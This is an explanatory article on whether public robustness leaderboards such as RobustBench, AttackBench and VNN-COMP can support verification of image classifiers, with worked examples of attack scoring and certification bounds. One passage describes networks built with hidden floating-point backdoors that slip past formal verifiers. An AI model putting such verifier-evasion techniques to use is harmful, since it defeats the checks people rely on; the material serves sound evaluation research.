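# Can Continuously Updated Public Rankings Support Robustness Verification?

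## What a public robustness ranking is and what it is asked to support

A public robustness ranking, or leaderboard, is an ordered list of benchmark results about attacks on AI models. Its maintainers intend to update it as new entries arrive. Some lists rank attacks, while others rank models that resist attack or programs that try to prove that no attack can succeed. The longest-running lists cover image classifiers, and the basic vocabulary comes from work on those models.

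### A small example

A classifier sorts small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cat, dog, ship and truck. Given ten photographs, it labels nine correctly. An attacker then looks for a change to the pixels of each photograph that makes the classifier give the wrong label but is too small to change what a person sees. For example, the classifier might answer "dog" for a photograph that a person still sees as a cat. A photograph altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

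A threat model states what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve, including how small the change must be. In a common threat model, the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier (the white-box setting), succeeds by causing any wrong label, and can change each pixel value by at most 8/255, or 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. This limit is called the perturbation budget, written ε. For a photograph x with correct label y and a classifier f, the attacker looks for a change δ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, whose photographs are larger and more varied. These limits come from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the true label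 should stay the same.

Suppose the attack succeeds on three of the nine photographs that the classifier had right. Six of the ten are still classified correctly, so the robust accuracy is 60%. The attack success rate depends on which definition is used. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, count only the inputs that the model first classified correctly, which gives three out of nine, or 33%. Cinà, Rony and colleagues, in *AttackBench*, define robust accuracy as one minus the attack success rate, so the photograph that the classifier got wrong from the start counts as a success that needed no change, which gives four out of ten, or 40%. Both definitions are reasonable, but anyone who compares attack success rates across papers has to check the denominator.

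In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench list classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly and 75.28% under attack at 8/255. On a test set of 10,000 photographs, the attack turns roughly 1,830 right answers into wrong ones.

### Three kinds of ranking

AttackBench ranks attacks using a score that reflects how close each one comes to the best result any of them found. Its project site lists 102 implementations of 20 attacks, run against nine models. The natural user is a researcher who has built a defence and must choose attacks to test it with. The choice matters because a weak attack makes any model look strong. Cinà, Rony and colleagues concluded from their results that researchers should test new defences with different attacks from the usual ones.

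RobustBench ranks defended models by their robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted framework in the area. Researchers use the list to see which ways of training a robust model work, and they can download many of the models and build on them. Bunzel used all 186 of its adversarially trained models to measure how much ordinary accuracy is lost in exchange for robustness, to help organisations decide whether to adopt such a model. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average about 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same architecture. AttackBench takes its undefended CIFAR-10 model and all four of its ImageNet models from RobustBench, so an error in one project can spread to another. *FastAT Benchmark* cautions against judging training methods by their rank, because the entries also differ in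 architecture, training budget and use of synthetic data, which may contribute as much to a high rank as the method does.

The third kind ranks programs that prove robustness. The main example is a yearly competition, VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that each instance, the competition's unit of work, consists of a network, a property to prove, and a time limit. The property might be that no image within ε of a given photograph receives a different label. A program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing for running out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. In 2026 a program called α,β-CROWN won the main track with 2344.0 points, ahead of Vibecheck with 2278.6. Eleven teams entered that year, up from the eight that Kaulen, Ladner and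 colleagues (2025) counted in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

People who need a proof use this ranking to choose their tool. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, picked α,β-CROWN because it had won every year from 2021 to 2025, and they also based their five-minute time limit on the competition's results. This is reasonable if one remembers that the organisers set out to compare scalability and speed. A high rank does not guarantee that all of a tool's verdicts are sound. NeuralSAT came fourth in 2026 with 94 answers that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample.

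The kinds can overlap. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, includes a leaderboard that ranks each pairing of a training method and a method for proving robustness by the share of inputs on which the proof succeeds.

### The claim and the reasons for it

The strongest public claim for such a ranking is about AttackBench. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) write that AttackBench tests every attack in the same set-up and "enables continuous updates, making it a reliable foundation for robustness verification". Much of their argument is a justified criticism of how researchers had evaluated attacks before.

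Researchers who proposed a new attack chose which models to test it on and which measure to report. Some reported the success rate at a fixed budget, others the median size of the change that fooled the model. Readers cannot convert one number into the other, so they often cannot tell from two papers which attack is better.

The attack code is another source of error. The maintainers of public attack libraries often rewrote an attack without checking their version against the original. Cinà, Rony and colleagues report five programming errors in the implementations they collected, some of which make the attack crash. A bug that doesn't cause a crash is worse, because an attack that runs to the end and finds few adversarial examples gives the same result as it would on a robust model.

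The last complaint is that limiting an attack's steps may not limit its total computation. An attack of this sort improves its guess step by step. Each step normally takes a forward pass, which runs the model on the current input, and a backward pass, which calculates how changing each pixel would affect the result. But some attacks restart several times or tune their own settings along the way, and a step limit doesn't count this extra work. AttackBench therefore sets a query budget, which limits the total number of forward and backward passes.

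These reasons support a fair comparison of attacks on the day someone runs it. The claim is much broader. It treats the best attack in the pool as a reliable basis for judging models, and it extends the results of one set of experiments to a list that stays reliable as it changes. Although the framework "enables" continuous updates, people still need to supply them.

Whether the further steps hold matters in practice. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues point to Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to be appropriately robust and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the Commission must also encourage benchmarks and measurement methods for this purpose, as appropriate. These duties begin on December 2, 2027 for some high-risk systems and on August 2, 2028 for others, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.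 Article 15 does not prescribe a leaderboard, but a public ranking is an obvious option for a company that has to show robustness and has no measurement method of its own.

### What "robustness verification" means

Le and Cao define robustness verification as formally proving that a network satisfies a robustness property, so an attack would not count. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction between auditing, which searches for violations, and verification, which certifies that there are none. A search that finds no violations does not prove that none exist. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues use the terms more loosely, writing of "evasion attacks for robustness verification" (an evasion attack alters the input of a finished model) and of tests "used to certify adversarial robustness", although AttackBench only runs tests.

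Robustness verification here means any procedure, whether testing or proof, for checking that a model keeps behaving correctly under attack. If the term covered only proofs, the claim that rankings support verification would fail by definition, because a ranking of attacks contains no proofs, however often it is updated. The broad sense is also closer to auditors' work. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) describes a robustness audit as a judgement on whether the available evidence supports a specific claim under stated conditions. Test results are one kind of evidence, alongside monitoring records, logs and documentation.

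### Why a single benchmark ages, and why updating it is awkward

A fixed classifier's measured robust accuracy on a fixed set of photographs can fall over time, even though its ordinary accuracy stays the same. Robust accuracy is measured using the attacks available at the time, and a better attack lowers it. Sometimes the fall is trivial and sometimes the defence collapses. Croce and colleagues cite work by Florian Tramèr and others, who broke many published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed or tuned for the particular defence under test. Several of the defences' inventors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own.

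Defences also improve. The top-ranked CIFAR-10 model in Croce and colleagues' paper dates from March 2021 and scored 66.58% under the standard attacks, almost nine points below the leader that Bunzel found. Anyone still using the old list would choose among models that others have since outperformed.

Croce and colleagues note that earlier robustness contests, held at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018, had a deadline and so could capture only the best defences at the time. Another project, RobustML, collected claims about defences and left it to the community to test them, but the tests came in too rarely to give a full picture of the field.

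So the list has to change, and each change makes it harder to compare with earlier versions. AttackBench scores every attack against the best results in the pool, so a strong new attack can lower the scores of older ones that work exactly as well as before. Corrections can also change a ranking. In May 2022 the RobustBench maintainers fixed a mistake in how they prepared images for one of their tests. According to the project's notes on Ecosyste.ms, the fix altered the ranking, so anyone who had cited the earlier order had cited an incorrect one. At VNN-COMP the rules and the problems change between editions. In 2026 the organisers tightened the conditions for a valid counterexample, and the teams vote on which benchmarks count in the main track. The organisers list benchmarks for tracking progress from year to year as an idea for the future.

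Practitioners want robustness audits to be both comparable and up to date. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for these audits. One requirement calls for standardised metrics, so that results are comparable across systems and audits. Another calls for repeated reassessment, or reassessment when attacks, data or models change. At least 60% of respondents agreed with each requirement, but they rated them one at a time and did not have to make the trade-offs that the maintainer of a ranking has to make.

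### Five tests of durability

If a ranking is to serve as a foundation for verification over several years, five things have to hold.

1. *The score means what people take it to mean.* Jung and Szyller give the example of a model with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255. The figure is an average over a test set, and it leaves open how fragile the most easily attacked inputs are. A buyer who reads it as a promise about every input has misread it.

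2. *The attacks are current.* A robustness score is only as good as the attacks behind it. AttackBench makes additions cheap, since its maintainers can add a new attack without rerunning the old ones, but cheapness does not guarantee that the important attacks arrive.

3. *Gaming is limited.* Once a list fixes its test, a team can build for the test. The RobustBench maintainers worry openly about defences over-adapted to their standard attacks, and Cinà, Rony and colleagues average each attack's score over several models so that nobody can climb by tuning to a single target.

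4. *Results stay comparable.* A user should be able to tell whether a model rose because it is better or because the yardstick moved. That calls for snapshots: dated, unchanging copies of the list with the code and data that produced it.

5. *Someone keeps maintaining the ranking.* This is the dullest requirement and perhaps the easiest to fail. RobustBench itself grew out of an earlier list, the AutoAttack leaderboard, which, according to the RobustBench site, nobody actively maintains any longer.

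## Deciding what a score can establish

Someone who consults a robustness ranking usually wants to know a model's true robust accuracy, which is its accuracy against every attack the threat model allows, not only those someone has tried. Nobody can measure this by testing every possible alteration. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 pixel values, and an attacker who may move each one by up to 8 steps in either direction has up to 17 choices for each, which makes about 10^3,780 altered versions of a single photograph. Researchers therefore use attacks to find an upper bound and certificates, which are proofs or statistical guarantees that no attack within the threat model succeeds on a given image, to find a lower bound.

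### An example with 1,000 images

Suppose attacks break 400 of 1,000 test images, counting those that the model gets wrong without any alteration. A verifier, meaning a program that tries to prove robustness, certifies 350 of the others. That leaves 250 images that no attack has broken and no proof covers. If all 250 are robust, the true robust accuracy is 60%, and if none are, it is 35%:

350/1,000 = 35% ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ 60% = (1,000 − 400)/1,000

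Then someone publishes a better attack that breaks 80 of the undecided images, which lowers the upper bound to 52%. The lower bound stays at 35%, because a correct certificate rules out both current and future attacks. If the new attack did break a certified image, either the certificate or the attack result would be wrong, so comparing the list of certified images with the list of broken ones is an easy check on both. If a better verifier then certified 100 of the 170 remaining undecided images, the lower bound would rise to 45% and the upper bound would stay at 52%.

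These bounds hold for the 1,000 images in the test set. To predict performance on new images of the same kind, one has to add sampling error, which is about three percentage points either way for a test set of this size.

According to Ladner and colleagues, the proposer of a VNN-COMP 2026 benchmark ran the verifier α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of several models, with 1,000 seconds per image. On one CIFAR-10 model, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, the verifier certified 66.04% of the images and timed out on 6.58%. On a wider version of the same network, it certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. If every run that finished in time reached a verdict, true robust accuracy lies between 66.04% and 72.62% for the narrower network and between 60.28% and 74.61% for the wider one. A ranking by certified accuracy puts the narrower network almost six points ahead, although the wider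 one might be more robust and just harder to verify.

### What a failed attack is worth

A successful attack produces an altered image, which anyone who has the model can check by measuring the change, running the model once and looking at the label. This check works even if the attack's code has bugs. If an attack fails, there is no altered image to check, and the search may have been too short.

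In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) illustrate how weak a failed attack can be as evidence of robustness. They trained small networks to misclassify particular altered inputs, chosen in advance, and to resist attack everywhere else. Then they attacked the networks from 1,000 random starting points with 5,000 steps each, and also with AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks. They kept only the 206 cases, across 26 models, in which every attack failed even though an adversarial example existed. These networks are artificial, and an ordinary model may have few such hidden adversarial examples, but nobody could tell from the attack results alone whether a network had them.

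A certificate is positive evidence of robustness, but outsiders cannot recheck it as easily as they can an altered image. When verifiers in the competition report a proof, they submit only the verdict, so a sceptic has to trust the program or run another one. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a long-term goal for VNN-COMP. For now, when two programs disagree, the organisers accept a valid counterexample over a claimed proof.

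### Kinds of verification

*SoK*, the survey by Linyi Li, Tao Xie and Bo Li, states the problem as a minimisation. A classifier gives each class a score and answers with the highest-scoring class. Take an image x₀ with correct label y, and a rival label k, and find the smallest lead that y has over k anywhere within the budget:

M(k) = min [f_y(x) − f_k(x)] over all x with ‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε

If M(k) is positive for every rival k, the image is robust. An attack tries particular images, so the smallest lead it finds is M(k) or larger. A verifier calculates a lower bound on M(k), and a positive bound for every rival proves that the image is robust.

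Verification is *complete* if the answer "not verified" guarantees that an adversarial example exists. It is *incomplete* if the answer can also mean that the verifier's bound was too loose. *Deterministic* verification never certifies an image that has an adversarial example. *Probabilistic* verification may, but only with a small probability that the user fixes in advance. At 0.1% per image, a test set of 10,000 images would produce at most ten false certificates on average.

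| Method | Completeness | Guarantee | Largest data set in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solvers and branch-and-bound | Complete | Deterministic | CIFAR-10 |
| Linear bounds on each neuron | Incomplete | Deterministic | Tiny ImageNet |
| Randomised smoothing | Incomplete | Probabilistic | ImageNet |

The table reflects a trade-off between scale and tightness. Complete verification is NP-complete, and the complete methods in the survey can take exponentially longer as the number of neurons grows. Faster methods replace each neuron's exact behaviour with simple upper and lower limits, and the slack in these limits typically leaves many robust images without a certificate. The survey also reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method is guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that a complete method would.

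Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's interior. It runs the model on many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the certified radius as

r = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the amount of noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning class's share of the vote, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, the radius is about 0.58 in Euclidean distance. The certificate covers only the voting procedure, so a company that deploys the underlying network without the vote, perhaps to save computing time, has no certificate.

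Complete methods can handle larger networks than they could at the time of the survey. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties that one benchmark specified for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But 18 chosen properties cover much less than a whole test set, and the timeouts on the much smaller CIFAR-10 networks show that the trade-off remains.

### A leaderboard of reported certificates

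Besides the survey's own measurements, the website of *SoK* has a leaderboard of the highest certified accuracies reported in papers. It ranks results separately by data set, way of measuring changes to the input, and budget. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255 per pixel value, the highest result is 68.2%, a probabilistic result from NeurIPS 2019, and the highest deterministic result is 63.78%, from ICLR 2024. At 8/255, a preprint is first with 41.78%, followed by a NeurIPS 2022 paper with 40.39%.

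That 41.78% and the 75.28% that the leading RobustBench model scores under attack at the same budget do not give a range for true robust accuracy, because they come from different models. Bounds can be combined only when they concern the same model, the same images and the same threat model.

Anyone can add a result or correct an error by editing a data file and sending a pull request, which is a proposed change that the maintainers can accept. This keeps the list open and easy to run, but it relies on people to contribute. The newest entries with a conference date are from ICLR 2024. The list is missing the 66.04% that α,β-CROWN certified for the competition's benchmark, which would beat every deterministic entry at 2/255. Someone who used the list in late 2026 to find the state of the art would be more than two years behind.

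The entries also differ in quality. The maintainers require at least 99.9% confidence for probabilistic certificates, but they read some of the figures off graphs in the papers. One entry has a warning that its certificates rule out only a switch to the second-placed class, which is not what certified accuracy normally means.

A more basic problem is that each research team trained and tuned its own models. *CTBench* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reimplemented the main methods for training certifiable networks and gave all of them a fair training schedule, the same quality of certification and properly tuned settings. Almost all the methods then beat their published results, by margins as large as the improvements usually reported for new methods. The advantage of recent methods over older ones shrank considerably.

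A badly tuned method yields a worse model, but the certified accuracy reported for that model can still be correct. Readers can therefore use the leaderboard to find what certified accuracy a published model has reached. It is a poor guide for choosing a training method, since an old method may rank low only because nobody has retuned it.

### Errors in verifiers

All of this assumes that the certificates are correct. Zhou and colleagues tested that assumption by running four verifiers on problems in which they had planted counterexamples, so any certificate would be false. Three of the four verifiers issued false certificates.

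α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT went wrong on networks with average-pooling layers, which shrink an image by averaging small patches of it. Both programs relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the patches sit exactly side by side. When they didn't, the library calculated wrong bounds without any warning. Its developers have fixed the bug. A cautious user who ran both programs and compared their answers could have missed it, because they shared the faulty code. (The team that found the bug includes Huan Zhang, who is also the faculty adviser of the α,β-CROWN team.)

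The third program, the 2023 version of Marabou, wrongly certified 19 of the 20 planted counterexamples in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. Its developers suspect the error comes from how it works with an outside solver, but nobody has established the exact cause. The same version had reported proofs for an entire vision-transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2023. No other entrant could produce a counterexample, and the proofs were found to be unsound only later.

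The competition is vulnerable to this because its organisers generally don't know the right answers. With 10 points for a right answer and minus 150 for a wrong one, guessing "robust" should raise a score on average only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. But a false proof loses points only if somebody finds a counterexample.

Something similar happened when the vision-transformer benchmark was used again in 2026. ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck. No program found a counterexample, so ACT got full marks. Its proofs may well be right, but after what happened in 2023 it would be unwise to rely on them until someone has checked them. SobolBox, which got full marks on two benchmarks, is a clearer case. It samples a network's outputs and infers from the samples whether a violation is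 possible, and its developer describes the resulting proofs as "high-confidence but unsound".

The penalties do matter where counterexamples are found. The 2026 competition included a version of the planted-counterexample benchmark, with 60 instances. α,β-CROWN solved 59 of them but gave one wrong answer and scored 440 points. Vibecheck solved only 53 but made no mistakes, and won with 530. Over the whole main track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 instances with that single error, and Vibecheck solved 3,108 with none. Four of the other eleven programs also had no wrong answers. A team at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

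The scoring helps explain how NeuralSAT came fourth despite giving 94 wrong answers. The organisers scale each benchmark so that the best program gets 100, and count a negative total as zero. All 94 errors were in two benchmarks, 86 of them in one. Without any penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored about 140 more of the possible 2,400 points and come third. The penalty is therefore severe for the first few errors in a benchmark but then stops growing, even though a user ought to keep losing trust in a program that makes 86 errors on one kind of problem.

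The published error counts also combine malformed counterexamples with false proofs. Agate came last with 955 errors, mostly because a last-minute bug spoiled the counterexamples it submitted. A ranking meant to support verification should count the two faults separately, because a malformed counterexample wastes a user's time, while a false proof could lead the user to deploy a fragile model.

### Real numbers and rounded ones

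Even a bug-free verifier can wrongly certify a network as robust, because most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the network rounds its results when it runs. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) used such errors to find inputs that contradicted a complete verifier's robustness claims.

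Careful verifiers now allow for rounding in their own calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that this is not enough, because the certificate still describes the network as computed with exact arithmetic. They built networks with a hidden component, or backdoor, that reacts to the hardware's precision or the order in which it adds numbers. One of these networks classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. All eight verifiers they tested missed backdoors of this type.

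Those backdoors were planted deliberately, so it matters whether models that nobody has tampered with have the same problem. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested both cases with a certifier that had been formally proved correct. On three ordinary models, Murray found false certificates only at budgets of around a millionth, which are far too small to matter in practice. At the usual budgets, a search among ordinary test images found none. Murray then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, which lowered each model's accuracy by less than two percentage points. The search now refuted 24, 204 and 370 certificates on the three models, or between 0.25% and 7.9% of those issued. Murray also built a certifier that accounts for rounding, and it rejected every certificate that the search had refuted.

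Rounding is probably a minor worry for a company that certifies a model it trained itself, but it is a bigger one for a public ranking because strangers submit the weights.

Rounding affects even counterexamples, which are supposed to be evidence that anyone can recheck. The VNN-COMP 2025 organisers found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, and so violate the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance and one that also accepted counterexamples within a millionth of violating the property. More proofs were refuted under the looser rule. SobolBox went from 55 wrong answers to 437, and two other programs, NNV and nnenum, swapped places in the ranking.

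The 2026 rules are a compromise. A counterexample counts fully only if it violates the property exactly when the network is run on a fixed software version. One that misses by no more than 0.0001 in the output still earns its finder 10 points, but the organisers don't use it to penalise a program that claimed to have proved the property. Ladner and colleagues accept that the verdict on a borderline case can still depend on the software that runs the network.

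### Certificates and security

Even a correct certificate for the network as deployed may not protect the system around it. Cullen and colleagues argue that certified robustness does not yet imply security, and that the word "guarantee" may do harm by leading people to think they need no other protection.

Their central point is that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything would earn a certificate for every photograph. Leaderboards avoid this problem because their test images have known labels, and certified accuracy counts only the images that the model gets right. A deployed system has no such labels. If an attacker alters a photograph before it reaches the model, the model may give a certified wrong answer, because images near the altered one get the same wrong answer. The operator therefore can't tell from the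 certificate whether an attack has taken place. An attacker who can see the certificates may also use them to locate adversarial examples.

The threat model can also leave out the real attack. A certificate against small pixel changes is unlikely to cover a rotated photograph. Most of the protection can disappear when the change is simply measured differently. A Euclidean certificate of radius r covers independent changes to every pixel value only up to r/√d, where d is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 photograph and a radius of 0.5, that is about 2.3/255. The certificate therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can change every value by the usual 8/255, even though 0.5 is the larger number.

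Cullen and colleagues argue that the false confidence may outweigh the benefit of having some protection rather than none. They offer arguments but no measurements for this claim about how buyers and managers behave. The criticism also applies at least as strongly to attack-based scores, which people can misread in the same ways and which come without a proof. It still justifies publishing every certified accuracy along with its data set, budget, way of measuring change and arithmetic.

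With those attached, a certificate from a correct verifier holds whatever attacks researchers publish later, which no test result can guarantee. If the verifier certified an image at 2/255 in 2023, the certificate still holds today for that network on that image.

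## Ranking attacks and updating the ranking

When a model is too large to prove robust, researchers have to rely on attacks, and AttackBench is meant to help them choose which ones to use. Cinà and colleagues rank attacks in five stages. They choose a set of models, run the attacks on each model with the same query budget, score each attack on each model, average each attack's scores over the models, and sort the attacks by average.

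### Choosing models and running attacks

Five of the nine models classify CIFAR-10 photographs. One of these is undefended, and the other four each use a different defence: training that makes certification easier, training meant to carry over to unfamiliar attacks, a design that hides useful gradients (calculated in the backward pass) from the attacker, and adversarial training (training on adversarial examples) with augmented data. Of the four ImageNet models, one is undefended and three are adversarially trained.

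In the second stage, each attack runs on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs or on 5,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs. AttackBench wraps the model in code that counts forward and backward passes. An attack may use up to 2,000 passes per photograph, which allows 1,000 steps if each step takes one forward and one backward pass. After that limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero for every query. The attack keeps running without crashing but can no longer improve its result. This enforces the limit without edits to the attack's code, which could introduce bugs.

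The wrapper also keeps the adversarial example with the smallest change found so far, whatever the attack returns at the end. The two can differ because an attack that looks for the smallest change may repeatedly shrink the change until the model labels the image correctly, then enlarge it until the model fails again. It might fool the model with a change of size 3 at step 400 and be at size 4 when its steps run out, or it might stop on an image that the model gets right. Maura Pintor and others previously found that some implementations return the last image anyway. Scoring them on that image would ignore a better example that the attack had already found.

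However, someone who installs a top-ranked attack and runs it without the wrapper may get the worse image. AttackBench's result files record both distances, so the maintainers could publish the difference.

Some attacks take a fixed budget ε and look for any adversarial example within it, rather than for the smallest change. To compare the two kinds, AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack ten times. It doubles or halves ε until it has one budget that works and one that fails, then narrows the gap between them. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes, so each gets about 200. A researcher who only wants the robust accuracy at 8/255 would use all 2,000 passes at that budget, where the attack might do much better than its rank suggests.

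The limit also puts slow attacks at a serious disadvantage. Most versions of the well-known Carlini–Wagner attack run for 10,000 steps by default and repeat that run several times. Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole procedure into 2,000 passes, so the attack's rank reflects its performance with far fewer steps than it normally takes.

### From distances to a score

Each run produces one distance per photograph, the size of the smallest change that fooled the model. These distances determine a curve of robust accuracy against budget. The curve starts at the model's accuracy on unaltered photographs (its clean accuracy) and falls as the budget grows. A strong attack makes the curve fall quickly, so the area under it is small.

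The third stage compares this curve with the attack frontier, which takes the smallest distance that any attack in the pool found on each photograph. The resulting score is called local optimality:

local optimality = (ρ × ε₀ − area under this attack's curve) / (ρ × ε₀ − area under the frontier's curve)

Here ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy, and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. An attack that achieves nothing leaves the full rectangle ρ × ε₀ under its curve and scores 0. One that matches the frontier scores 1. (The formula in the AttackBench paper has ρ(ε₀) where the clean accuracy belongs, which a programmer shouldn't copy literally. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write it correctly.)

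Take four photographs that the model classifies correctly, and two attacks that need changes of these sizes:

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| Attack B | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Frontier | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The frontier reaches zero accuracy at 7, so ε₀ = 7. On each photograph, an attack gets ε₀ minus its distance, or zero if the distance is larger than ε₀. A gets 5 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 9, B gets 4 + 4 + 0 + 0 = 8, and the frontier gets 5 + 4 + 2 + 0 = 11. Dividing by the frontier's total gives A a score of 9/11 = 0.82 and B a score of 8/11 = 0.73. The areas in the formula are these totals divided by four, but the four cancels in the ratio.

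Which attack is better depends on the budget. At a budget of 3, B breaks two photographs and A breaks one, while at 5, A breaks three and B still breaks two. The score averages over all budgets up to ε₀, which makes sense if nobody can say which budget matters. It is less useful to a researcher who has already chosen 8/255, or about 0.03. For the CIFAR-10 model built for certification, the published curves run to 0.5, a budget at which an attacker can turn every photograph into the same grey square. Most of an attack's score on that model therefore depends on changes far too large to count as adversarial in the usual sense. For the model trained to resist unfamiliar attacks, the curves stop at around 0.004, a smaller budget than for the undefended model.

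A single photograph that is hard to attack can also set ε₀ for the whole test set. If the example had a fifth photograph on which both attacks needed a change of 20, ε₀ would be 20, A and B would both get 60, the frontier would get 63, and both attacks would score 0.95. A would lose its lead because of a photograph on which the two attacks do equally well.

The fourth stage averages local optimality over the models to give global optimality:

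global optimality = (sum of the attack's local optimality scores) / (number of models)

The fifth stage ranks the attacks by this average. AttackBench keeps separate lists for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and for each way of measuring the size of a change.

### Which attacks led

Cinà and colleagues reached 102 implementations by counting a program once for each measure of change it supports. They ran all 102 on the five CIFAR-10 models (510 runs) and 35 of them on the four ImageNet models (140 runs). That is 650 runs, but the paper gives a total of 815.

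| Measure of change | CIFAR-10: first and second | ImageNet: first and second |
|---|---|---|
| Number of changed values (ℓ0) | σ-zero 0.984, FMN 0.853 | σ-zero 0.998, FMN 0.875 |
| Sum of the changes (ℓ1) | PDPGD 0.932, APGD 0.909 | APGD 0.980, PDPGD 0.973 |
| Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | DDN 0.929, APGD 0.929 | DDN 0.986, APGDt 0.981 |
| Largest single change (ℓ∞) | APGDt 0.976, APGD 0.975 | APGDt 0.992, PDPGD and FMN 0.982 |

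APGDt is a version of APGD that targets several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. Because APGD is a fixed-budget attack, it had to split its passes over ten runs, and it still did this well.

σ-zero is far ahead of its rivals, and it would be hard to justify leaving it out of a test where the attacker may change only a few values. The other lists are much closer. With Euclidean distance on CIFAR-10, the top five attacks lie within 0.021 of each other, while DDN's own score varies from 0.832 to 0.980 depending on the model. The exact order at the top tells a researcher very little. The list is better at exposing weak attacks. DeepFool and FGSM, two old and widely implemented attacks, score at best 0.468 and about 0.63 for the largest single change.

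The main argument for combining attacks is that every attack missed some smaller changes that others found. None reached a global score of 1, and on the model built for certification, the best attack scored 0.887 with Euclidean distance.

The top-ranked attack also isn't always the best choice when running time matters. For the sum of changes on ImageNet, APGD beat PDPGD by 0.007 but took about three times as long. VFGA was the fastest of the leading attacks that change few values, but its success rate fell from 94.4% on CIFAR-10 to 63.6% on ImageNet.

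Some of the leading attacks come from the people who run the ranking. Cinà, Pintor and Battista Biggio helped invent σ-zero, and Jérôme Rony and Ismail Ben Ayed helped invent DDN. The scores follow mechanically from the distances, so this overlap doesn't make them wrong. But the same people also chose the models and the query budget, which both affect the order. It would be useful for an outside group to repeat the ranking with its own choices.

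### Adding an attack

Suppose someone submits attack C, which needs changes of 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the four photographs in the first example. C matches or beats both older attacks on every photograph, so it becomes the frontier, and ε₀ falls from 7 to 5.

| | Total before | Score before | Total after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 9 of 11 | 0.82 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Attack B | 8 of 11 | 0.73 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
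| Attack C | – | – | 6 of 6 | 1.00 |

A and B have swapped places although neither has changed. A had earned four of its nine points by breaking photographs 3 and 2 at a distance of 5, and those results earn no points now that ε₀ is 5. B loses less because it broke its first two photographs at a distance of 3.

On a single model, old attacks can swap places only if ε₀ falls, because nothing else about the pool affects their totals. If C had only improved the frontier on an easier photograph, A and B would have lost the same proportion of their scores. When scores are averaged over several models, even a proportional loss on one model can change the order, without any new evidence about the old attacks. For example, DDN and APGD are almost exactly level on average on CIFAR-10 with Euclidean distance. DDN is stronger on the model built for certification (0.887 against 0.811), and APGD is stronger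 on the gradient-hiding model (0.928 against 0.832). If the next attack improves the frontier on the certification model, DDN loses more and APGD takes the lead, whereas an improvement on the gradient-hiding model puts DDN ahead.

Adding a stronger attack can even raise an old attack's score. Suppose the frontier is at 2, 9 and 10 on three photographs, and an old attack matches it on the first but fails on the second. The old attack scores 8/9 = 0.89. If a new attack then breaks the third photograph at 9, ε₀ falls to 9 and the old attack scores 7/7 = 1, although it still can't break the second photograph. Scores from different dates therefore can't be compared, even as a rough sign of progress, unless someone has kept a snapshot of the pool.

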